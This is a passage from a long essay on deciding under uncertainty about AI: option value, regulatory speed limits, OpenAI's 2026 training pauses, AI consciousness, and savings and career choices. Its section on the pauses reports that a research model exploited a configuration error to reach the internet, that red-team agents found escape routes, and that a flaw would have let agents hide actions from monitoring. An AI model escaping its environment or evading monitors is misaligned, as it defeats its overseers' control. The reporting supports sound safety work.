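where E means the average over what the country might learn, and "keep" and "clear" are the values of the two later choices. The first term lets the country choose after learning, and the second makes it choose beforehand. The option value is never negative, and it is zero if waiting teaches nothing. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher also shows that it is mathematically equivalent to the value that financial economists put on being able to postpone an investment.

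Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that, in Arrow and Fisher's original case, information about the consequences of development arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can improve their tests while a model stays unreleased, but some faults appear only when people use it.

### When waiting increases the loss

The forest doesn't deteriorate while the country waits, but according to the OECD chapter, the damage from climate change grows during a delay. Governments then face two risks, spending money they can't recover and allowing warming they can't reverse.

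A forecast of harm from AI may have the same structure. Suppose a precaution costs 20, the danger has a 30% chance of being real, and if it is real, the loss without the precaution would be 100. Acting now costs 20 and never acting has an expected cost of 30, so acting is better if those are the only choices. But if everyone will know the truth next year, the government can wait and pay for the precaution only if the danger is real.

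If waiting makes 30 of the loss unavoidable, it has an expected cost of 0.3 × (30 + 20), or 15, and is better than acting now. If it makes 60 unavoidable, the expected cost is 0.3 × (60 + 20), or 24, and the government should act now. Writing *u* for the unavoidable part of the loss and *C* for the cost of the precaution, acting now is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *u*)

| Loss that waiting makes unavoidable | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Threshold for acting now |
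|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | none (always wait) |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 40% |
| 60 | 24 | 20 | 25% |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

In the last row, waiting is so harmful that the threshold is the same as if the government had to decide immediately.

The table also assumes that the answer is certain to arrive within the year. If 30 of the loss becomes unavoidable and the year passes without an answer, the best choice is to take the precaution then, for a total expected cost of 29. Waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of an answer within the year is above about 64%.

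The speed of learning therefore matters as much as the size of the danger. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes the same point about climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

### Learn then act, or act then learn

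*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that people who expect to know more later should be more careful now only under certain conditions. In its model, people consume a substance that may turn out to be toxic over two periods, and the damage depends on the total they consume. Gollier, Jullien and Treich use the model to examine whether people who expect better scientific evidence before the second period should consume less in the first.

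Expecting better evidence later has two opposing effects on how much people should consume now. The evidence will help them adapt, so they have less reason to worry and can consume more. But they may also consume heavily after good news, which exposes them to more risk if the news is wrong, and this is a reason to consume less now. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain. In several important cases, the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion.

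With a common type of utility function, this condition holds only if a 10% rise in income increases a rich person's well-being more than a poor person's. If it increases both equally, expecting to learn more later doesn't change what people should do now. Estimates of how the two gains compare vary too much to settle which case applies.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition is met. In a numerical example that meets it, people who expect a signal that is right 70% of the time reduce early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if they can't later remove the toxic substance faster than it decays naturally. When prudence is too low, the two effects conflict, and the result can be more caution or less.

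Neither a government restricting AI nor an AI company carrying on can justify its choice merely by saying that scientists will soon know more. Both also need to say what will become irreversible in the meantime.

### Starting small

When people can learn about a technology only by using it, they can learn more from a small trial than from waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, compares deploying a system throughout a company, waiting for a better one, and paying a limited amount for a pilot. A company that waits keeps its money free but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices.

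The paper cites a warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions isn't always a real option. To have one, a company needs a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful decision still to make. A hospital that tries a diagnostic system in one ward, with written criteria for abandoning it, meets these conditions. If it dismissed its radiologists on the first day, it would already be committed, even if it called the project a trial.

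*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers how a regulator could apply similar reasoning to a whole technology. People learn about the technology as its use expands, but expansion may also spread a danger that nobody can reverse, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends a speed limit that caps how far a developer may expand the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and the developer can always go more slowly.

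The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself with only its own information. A developer who knows more may have good reason to go slower, because it can then stop at a lower level if bad news comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed outcome across all the ways the developer might learn, even if the developer captures too much of the gains or bears too little of the harm. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

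The model includes only one developer, so it leaves out the main practical objection to slowing down AI, that a foreign competitor could expand faster while the first developer obeyed the limit. The regulator also has to understand the technology well enough to work out the right speed.

### Sandboxes and triggers

A regulatory sandbox applies a similar idea to a single product. The company tests the product under supervision, for a limited time and with a limited number of users. Kaivanto uses sandboxes to keep products in the range where evidence can still change the decision, and says that the regulator and the company learn more about the costs of error. They can then change the rules, the product or how the company sells it.

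Small trials are much better at finding common harms than rare ones. Suppose a company plans to sell a product to a million people and first tries it on 1,000. If the product harms 1% of users, the trial is almost certain to reveal the problem, and about 10 people suffer instead of 10,000. If it harms one user in 100,000, the trial has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A trial that goes well is therefore weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, and it may be useless if a model causes harm only when it has access to resources that the sandbox lacks.

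Companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to a particular test result or alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes one such rule. When OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

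The rule reflects a low threshold. If a short pause does a thousandth as much harm as an escape, it is worth pausing whenever the chance of a real escape is above about 0.1%. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue also means staff don't have to argue about the threshold during an emergency. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

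A trigger for action can't work if monitoring misses the behaviour that should set it off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it actually used, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

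### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

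The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the largest planned training run remained on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. The delay therefore had option value, because OpenAI was using it to learn.

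The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI corrected the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

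The 11-day pause was probably worthwhile, because it uncovered several escape routes. It was also easy to reverse, because the models were still on OpenAI's computers and the company could restart training when it chose. Pausing after a release would have achieved less if the model had already caused damage elsewhere or if people had already downloaded copies. But OpenAI alone decided to resume, so the pauses don't show how the company would behave if the tests kept finding problems for a year.

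Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to keep the option of a longer pause. The company had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it removed that pledge from its safety policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic could restart its computers after a pause, but it might never regain customers or researchers lost to a rival.

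A pledge to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when it has the most reason to drop the pledge. After removing its pledge, Anthropic still chose to postpone its next model later in the year, but outsiders could no longer rely on such a delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating their pace, Fortune reports. With coordination, each company would lose less by pausing because its competitors would be waiting too.

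### When the claim is that an AI system is conscious

Testing first is much harder when the claim is that an AI system is conscious, and either error may be grave. If people wrongly believe that a system can suffer, they may hesitate to shut it down when it is dangerous, or neglect people and animals for its sake. They may give votes or property to software that its owner can copy a million times. A company could also exploit customers' sympathy for a chatbot. But if people ignore a system that does suffer, copying it could multiply the suffering, and whole industries might depend on the system by the time anyone recognised that it suffers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the term "full rights dilemma" for the choice between granting and denying full rights to systems that may be conscious.

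When both errors are this serious, an answer can be very valuable, but nobody knows how to get one. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. If conscious and unconscious models are equally likely to say they are suffering, the statement provides no evidence of consciousness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*.

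Birch recommends precautions proportionate to the risk when evidence supports a realistic possibility that a being is sentient. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate. They would ask whether a measure is acceptable in principle, does enough to reduce the risk, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar cases. He also argues that AI regulation should go beyond what current systems would justify, because the technology could change faster than the law.

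*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about what AI companies should do. They think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems with an appropriate level of moral concern. A company can do these things without giving a model any rights.

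The threshold formula supports such modest steps. Suppose the loss from ignoring a system that suffers is 100. A measure that imposes a loss of 60 and prevents the whole 100 is worthwhile only if the probability that the system suffers is above 60%. One that imposes a loss of 0.1 and prevents a tenth of the 100 is worthwhile above 1%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the system suffers should reject the first measure and adopt the second.

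Anthropic took two such steps in 2025. It allowed some of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing a model costs little and lets the company put off deciding whether to delete it, which could not be undone. But storage doesn't help a model that may be suffering while people use it.

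Even measures that are easy to adopt can have side effects. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch warns that millions of users may mistake mimicry for human-like consciousness, while a genuine but very alien form of consciousness could develop without anyone recognising it. Telling users that conscious AI is impossible would reduce the first danger but make people less likely to look for the alien form. Taking the possibility seriously in public could encourage more users to believe that their chatbot loves them. A company that lets a model end conversations therefore needs to explain that this feature isn't evidence that the model has feelings.

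### Uncertainty that lasts too long

The main objection to testing first is that the uncertainty may last until it is too late to respond. Consciousness is an extreme example. Kaivanto notes that people who want immediate precautions on AI fear that the chance to avoid the worst outcomes will have passed by the time the science is certain. Waiting would then have no option value.

People also disagree about what counts as waiting. In the forest example, the country that waits leaves the trees standing, but if a government waits to regulate AI, companies keep building it. That is closer to letting the clearing continue while the country studies the species. Opponents of regulation can reply that a ban may also become permanent, as Bostrom fears, and that patients who die for lack of a treatment can't be brought back. Both sides can therefore claim to be protecting an option, so they have to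 argue about which losses would be harder to recover.

A government that waits for better evidence could keep postponing its decision because the answer always seems a year away. One safeguard is to set a deadline. The government could decide to adopt the precaution if nobody has found a reliable test for a certain danger by the end of next year. The deadline should come before the loss from waiting exceeds the value of what the government expects to learn. Setting it requires a forecast of when the danger will arrive, and such forecasts are uncertain.

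Testing first is therefore good advice for a new medical product, and for an AI agent if engineers can find its escape routes in a few weeks. It is much weaker advice for a danger that shows no clear signs until it is out of control. There, it makes more sense to take inexpensive precautions immediately and use the extra time they provide to look for better evidence.

### Whether better forecasts would change any decision

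Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development think AI timelines get far too much attention. They believe a pause would be right whether AI became dangerous in two years or ten, so a slightly better forecast wouldn't change what they do. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones that turned out to be worse. Part of the mistake is treating the middle of a forecast as a deadline, when AI could arrive much later and work left unfinished when it arrives could still have value.

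Others agree about the mistake but still want better forecasts. They argue that knowing more about when the most important decisions will come would help people choose what to work on. Forecasts based on evidence have also persuaded people in government to take AI seriously. The campaigners answer that officials will pay more attention once the public is worried, and that precise dates cause panic and lead people to argue about the date instead of the danger.

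The value of a forecast depends on the alternatives. Suppose a researcher can choose a four-year project worth 100 if it finishes before AI transforms the field, or a one-year project worth 50 either way. If there is an even chance that AI will arrive first and make the unfinished long project worthless, both projects are worth 50 on average, and knowing the date would raise that average by 25. If the short project is worth only 10, the researcher should choose the long one without a forecast, and knowing the date adds just 5. If the long project would still be worth 50 when interrupted, it is never the worse choice, so knowing the date adds nothing.

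The campaigners are therefore right about measures that work equally well on any timeline and projects that produce benefits along the way. But they are wrong about decisions that take a long time to carry out and bring little value until the end, such as building a power station or training for a new profession. For these decisions, the full range of possible dates matters more than the median, which is also why the philosopher Toby Ord recommends hedging between early and late arrival.

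## The view that one should plan for the outcomes one can affect

Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years still has to decide whether to pay into a pension. The money may be useless if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, but the saver will need it if life goes on much as before. Some people conclude that they should plan mainly for the futures in which their own choices matter, even if other futures are more likely.

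To apply this idea, they would multiply the probability of each future by the difference their choice makes there, and act if the sum is positive:

sum of (probability × difference) > 0

The difference is how much better off they would be in that future if they acted than if they did not, so it is negative where acting is the worse choice. If there are only two futures, one where a claim is true and one where it is false, the sum is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, where *a* and *b* are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The sum is positive when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), the threshold from the first section, so the principle extends the same rule to any number of futures.

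A future in which the choice makes no difference adds nothing to the expected difference between the options, however probable it is. Suppose a saver choosing between two pension funds sees a 60% chance that AI will make the choice irrelevant, a 30% chance of an ordinary future in which a broad fund ends up $50,000 ahead, and a 10% chance of an AI boom in which a technology fund ends up $100,000 ahead. The broad fund is better by an expected $5,000. If the technology fund would instead end up $200,000 ahead in a boom, it would be better by an expected $5,000, even though a boom is the least likely of the three futures. The principle can therefore favour planning for an ordinary future or for a strange one.

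### Ordinary plans

Some people who expect AI to cause serious changes within two to five years plan for them at work and ignore them at home. Someone who builds systems for detecting new pathogens has reason to hurry, because AI could help an attacker design one. The same person may compare solar panels with a heat pump using past electricity prices, and accept bookings a year ahead. These choices can be consistent, because extremely capable AI would probably make life either very good or very bad, and household decisions would make little difference in either case. Those decisions matter most if AI changes life no more than the internet did.

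The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI will very likely wipe out everything of value if people build it reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he still tells readers to live a normal life and prepare for a normal future. He argues that such a future might happen, and that being unprepared for it would be stressful long before it arrived. He also thinks people who have committed everything to the world ending find it hard to admit a mistake. Living as though there were no tomorrow stops being fun within months, he argues, and even the shortest forecasts leave enough years for people to face the consequences.

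He advises against large debts, except for a mortgage. Someone who borrows $50,000 at 8% owes about $86,000 after seven years. If the world ends before then, they have had $50,000 of extra spending that they never repay. If it doesn't, they are $36,000 worse off. Borrowing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the world ending within the seven years is above 36/86, or 42%. But a burst of extra spending usually brings less enjoyment per dollar than the repayments later take away. If it brings half as much, the gain is worth only $25,000 and the loss grows to $61,000, which raises the threshold to 71%.

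Someone who would give up on the future only if the probability of disaster reached 80% will behave much the same at 1% and at 40%. So when people who fear AI keep paying into a pension, this shows only that they aren't nearly certain of disaster. Critics sometimes say these people would stop saving if they really believed their own claims. Mowshowitz complains that this demand for proof also lets other people ignore the risk, on the grounds that nobody is willing to bet their life on it.

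Nuclear war offers a precedent. Mowshowitz writes, without giving a source, that strategists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. If the story is true, those who reached old age had less money saved because they had expected a war that didn't happen, however likely it had been.

### When to stop saving

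Suppose a saver is deciding whether to act on the claim that AI will make savings irrelevant. Stopping saving is a false alarm if the future is ordinary, and continuing is a miss if the claim is true. If the false alarm would cost four times as much as the miss, *a* is 4 and *b* is 1. The threshold is then 4/5, so the saver should stop only if they give the claim a probability above 80%.

The figure of four is an assumption, but savers can work out their own. Let *R* be the well-being that a dollar saved today will bring in an ordinary retirement, compared with spending it now. Saving costs 1 in either future and returns *R* only in the ordinary one, so it is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*R* is greater than 1. The saver should stop when

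*p* > 1 − 1/*R*

A cost ratio of four corresponds to an *R* of 5. Suppose a saver now spends $50,000 a year and would otherwise retire on $20,000 a year, and investments double in value after inflation by then. If a given percentage rise in spending always adds the same well-being, an extra dollar in retirement is worth 2.5 times as much as one today. Each dollar saved becomes two in retirement, each worth 2.5 times as much as a dollar today, so *R* is 5.

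| Retirement spending already secured | Value of saving another dollar (*R*) | Stop saving if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year | 5 | 80% |
| $50,000 a year | 2 | 50% |
| $80,000 a year | 1.25 | 20% |

The threshold falls as savings grow, so a moderate probability is a reason to save somewhat less rather than to stop saving altogether. On these assumptions, a person who ignored AI would save until they had secured $100,000 a year, while someone who gave the claim a 30% chance would stop at about $70,000. Mowshowitz doesn't do this calculation, but he similarly advises people to keep saving most, but not all, of what they usually would.

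People in the United States can empty a retirement account early by paying a 10% penalty plus the income tax due, so locking money away is less of a problem than it seems. If tax would otherwise take one percentage point off a 7% annual return, the account's tax advantage makes up for the penalty after about 11 years. Someone who is fairly sure of needing the money within five years should therefore use an ordinary account. For everyone else, the penalty is a modest price for being able to decide later, and emptying the account today would mean paying it before they know whether they need to.

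### If wealth matters more during the transition

These thresholds assume that savings are worthless if AI transforms the world, but savings could instead be more valuable than ever. If AI does most of the work, wages may fall so far that people have to live on what they already own or on what their government gives them. Mowshowitz notes that starting with capital would be very important in some of these worlds. Others speculate that a person's wealth at a crucial moment could decide whether they get treatments that greatly extend life.

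Even a small chance of this can reverse the decision to stop saving. Suppose someone whose *R* is 5 gives a transformed future a probability of 85%, which is above the 80% threshold. If savings are worthless in that future, a dollar saved is worth 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, which is less than a dollar spent now. But saving becomes worthwhile if there is more than a 1.25% chance that AI will make a saved dollar worth 20 times as much as one spent today.

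The 20 is a guess, though, and a higher guess would lower the required chance further. At 1,000 times, the required chance would be 0.025%, and the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging. Savings might also lose their value through inflation, confiscation or the failure of the companies they were invested in. Because wealth might matter, it makes sense to give some transformed futures a value above zero, but that possibility is a poor reason to give up most present pleasures.

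The same issue arises in deciding what to own. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a forum post from April 2026, is by someone who considers an AI disaster the most likely outcome but has planted avocado trees that will take about a decade to bear fruit. The writer and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025 because they reasoned that if they were still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably be worthless for one reason or another.

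Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance that the owners survive and the shares become worthless, and a 10% chance that they survive and the shares quadruple. If we count only money the owners survive to spend, $100 of shares has an expected value of 0.1 × $400, or $40, while $100 of cash has an expected value of 0.5 × $100, or $50. This result would be the same even if the shares soared just before a catastrophe.

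The post compares hedging to a wheat farmer's bet. The farmer grows 100 bushels at a total cost of $550 and will sell them for $4 to $8 each, so the result could range from a $150 loss to a $250 profit. If the farmer also bets that wheat will be cheap, the bet makes money when the crop sells for little and loses money when it sells well. A translator could use this reasoning to buy AI shares, which would probably do well if AI takes translators' work. The couple and the translator would be applying the same principle but making opposite decisions, because they worry about different futures. How much to stake on such a bet is a separate question, since a wrong one can be ruinous.

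Some dangers are impossible to hedge against. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and a bet on the collapse of the financial system is little better, because whoever owed the money would probably be unable to pay.

### Betting on early arrival

For people choosing what to work on, the principle often favours planning for a different future. A household can only prepare for whatever AI brings, but a researcher or an official may be able to make a catastrophe less likely. Some people who do this work argue that they should plan mainly for transformative AI arriving soon, even if it will probably come later.

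People who plan for advanced AI arriving early believe their work makes more difference in that case. Few people are working on the problem now, so one more adds a larger share of the total effort than one more will in ten years. They can base a plan for the next three years on today's companies, governments and models, all of which may change by 2040. If advanced AI arrives early, others will also have less time to reduce the danger.

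Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Suppose also that a year of work aimed at late arrival does one unit of good if AI comes late, and a year aimed at early arrival does *k* units if it comes early. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, the work aimed at early arrival is better when 0.2*k* is greater than 0.8, which means *k* is above 4. But work aimed at early arrival can still be useful if AI comes late. If it would do a quarter of a unit of good then, *k* only has to be above 3.

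It is hard to say whether *k* is that large. A future can be very dangerous without anyone having much chance to improve it, and if AI arrives within two years, a newcomer may not have time to do much. The people best placed to bet on early arrival already have relevant skills, or jobs in the companies and agencies that would make the decisions.

### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI instead of choosing between early and late. He defines transformative AI loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

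He has two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree so much that no one should be confident that their own group is right, and many individual forecasts already span a wide range of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then, and a 10% chance that it will arrive only after 2050. Someone who planned only for 2028 would ignore most of his forecast.

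Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he thinks people who already work on AI risks are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival.

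His own example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first, the book has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project has its effect, the slow project is better than a quick one when it would be worth more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much if completed in time. That threshold is 1.25 times for the book and 2 times for a project that finishes in 2038, when Ord's probability reaches 50%.

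Many slow projects could meet that threshold. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. After 17 years, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord estimates that they have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. But people tend to remember the organisations that succeeded, so examples like this overstate what the average slow project achieves.

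Ord says that extra work on AI safety and governance is worth more now, while the fields are neglected, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing a slow project too late. If a given contribution did three times as much good today as in five years, a book would have to be 3.75 times as valuable as the quick project, up from 1.25 times when only the risk of lateness is counted. For typical careers, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

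Slow projects should also depend less on current circumstances. A campaign built around one president or one leading AI company may have lost its purpose by 2035, while a trained researcher or a new academic field is more likely to remain useful.

### A sprint or a degree

A first-year student who wants to reduce the risks from AI might have to choose between sprinting, which means studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute immediately, and staying at university to build deeper skills. Suppose sprinting would achieve 5 units of good if transformative AI came soon and 2 if it came later, while staying at university would achieve 0 if it came soon and 50 if it came later.

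If AI is equally likely to come soon or later, the sprint is worth 3.5 on average and slow study is worth 25. Compared with slow study, sprinting gains 5 if AI comes soon and loses 48 if it comes later, so it is better only if the chance of early arrival is above 48/53, or about 91%. A student who is 80% sure of early arrival should still stay at university.

The answer depends almost entirely on numbers that the student has made up.

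| Assumptions | Chance of early arrival needed to justify the sprint |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 91% |
| Slow study still achieves 2 if AI comes soon | 94% |
| Slow study achieves 10, not 50, if AI comes later | 62% |
| Sprint achieves 50, not 5, if AI comes soon | 49% |
| Slow study achieves 10 if AI comes later, and sprint achieves 50 if it comes soon | 14% |

A student who gives early arrival a 30% chance should stay at university in the first four cases and leave in the last. The student could therefore learn more by better estimating what each path would achieve than by reading another forecast of when AI will arrive. Graduates a few years ahead could describe what each path led to, and the student could do a summer research project to find out how much they can contribute now, without giving up their place at university.

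The calculation also treats the choice as permanent. A student who stays for a year can still leave if AI advances faster than expected, and would lose only the head start. Returning to school after a long absence may be harder, so accounting for this flexibility usually makes staying more attractive.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known career advice based on a claim about AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

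Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed said their number had grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, but the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12%, which barely kept up with population growth.

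Hinton was closer to right about the technology than about the profession. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), Deena Mousa writes that a model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that later models outperformed radiologists in tests for hundreds of diseases. But a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, and each model can usually be used to answer only one question about one kind of scan. Regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading.

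Making scans faster to read can also increase demand for them. Mousa notes that after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. In 2025, Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. As with the translator in the first section, one could not tell from a claim about a task what would happen to the job.

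If US hospitals had followed his advice and taken on no new trainees from 2017, they would now be missing about five graduating classes, or roughly 5,000 radiologists out of about 39,000. Training a replacement takes at least five years, so a shortage would be slow to repair. If hospitals had kept training and demand had fallen, they could have reduced trainee numbers then. This difference justified a high threshold for stopping all training. An individual medical student who chose another speciality in 2016 risked much less, because they would still have become a well-paid doctor.

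The past decade is limited evidence about the next one. A doctor who starts training in 2026 will begin practising around 2031 and may work into the 2060s, and Mousa accepts that a sharp rise in AI's capabilities could change the outlook. A study in the journal NEJM AI, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟* (2026), sorted $45 billion of Medicare payments by whether the service required a doctor's physical presence. Services that did not require it made up 96% of payments in diagnostic radiology and 7% in dermatology. The researchers did not forecast job losses or test whether AI could perform those services safely.

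That 96% seems to conflict with a 2012 study, cited by Mousa, in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. But Medicare doesn't pay separately for everything radiologists do, and the 2012 study also counted teaching and other duties that many radiologists don't have. Someone deciding whether to enter the field should find out which of radiologists' other tasks an employer would still pay a person to do if software read the scans.

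Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that US programmes offered 1,478 training positions in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, while the number of applicants fell. According to the Association of Program Directors in Radiology, the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023. A Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that exaggerated fears of AI could put students off and worsen the shortage.

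But AI may have little to do with the decline. In a survey of 401 Canadian medical students and trainee doctors, summarised by the trade site RT Medical, only 2.5% said AI had been extremely influential in their decision about radiology, though 57% reported a slight or moderate effect.

### Who has changed their plans

Other students report larger changes. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 US college students in October 2025. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42% of bachelor's degree students had thought at least a fair amount about changing their major because of AI, as had 56% of students on shorter associate degrees. The combined figure was 47%, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026).

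Far fewer students had changed subject because of AI. Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students' academic choices* puts the share at 16% (21% of men and 12% of women). Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* mentions a separate survey by Superhuman in which 22% had changed because of worries about the job market, though those worries may not all be about AI.

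The Gallup respondents came from a panel that people choose to join, so they may not represent all students. The survey also relies on students' own explanations, and someone who was already unhappy with a subject might give AI as the reason for leaving it. Enrolment records would show how many students changed subject, but not why.

Changing subject because of AI can be reasonable. Suppose a student believes that switching would save $200,000 in lifetime earnings if AI devalued their present subject, and otherwise wouldn't affect their earnings. A first-year student who would lose $10,000 worth of courses by switching should do so if the probability that AI will devalue their subject is above 5%. A third-year student who would need an extra year, at a cost of $70,000, should wait until it is above 35%. Both calculations assume that the new subject is safe from AI, which is hard to know.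 In 2023, Mowshowitz advised readers to lean towards learning to code, because if AI wiped out demand for coding, they would have much bigger problems. But AI has turned out to be especially good at programming, partly because a computer can check whether code works, so demand for beginner programmers could fall long before AI transforms everything else.

Examples of people changing how they save are anecdotal. In the comments on *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a former employee says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, doesn't offer its staff a retirement plan. Such a policy applies one estimate of the risk to every employee, including those who are less sure or have less saved. Employees can still save on their own, but without their employer's help.

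### Cheap steps and costly ones

People don't need a precise forecast to take steps that would be useful anyway, such as keeping money for emergencies. Suppose keeping $30,000 in cash costs someone $900 a year in lost returns, and the protection it gives against illness or an ordinary redundancy is worth $600 a year, so the net cost is $300 a year. If losing a job to AI without that money would cost them another $10,000, because they would have to borrow or take the first job on offer, the cash is worth keeping once the yearly chance of losing the job that way reaches 3%.

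Learning to use AI tools takes little more than a subscription and some evenings, and it gives people direct evidence of what AI can do in their own work. The main danger is relying on the tools too early. A trainee translator who lets a machine write every first draft may never learn to notice its mistakes. Trainees can avoid this by writing their own version first and then comparing it with the machine's.

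An employer can reduce the risk of retraining for its staff. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) describes an 18-month course at the University of California, San Francisco, for staff who want to become radiologic technologists, the people who operate scanners. Median pay for technologists in the area is about $142,000. The university pays the $15,000 cost per trainee, and trainees keep their jobs, so an employee risks little by enrolling even if demand later falls. The paper also suggests that AI is removing the routine work through which beginners enter many occupations, but it gives no figures for this, and O'Donnell and Jones both run training programmes that would benefit if employers believed it.

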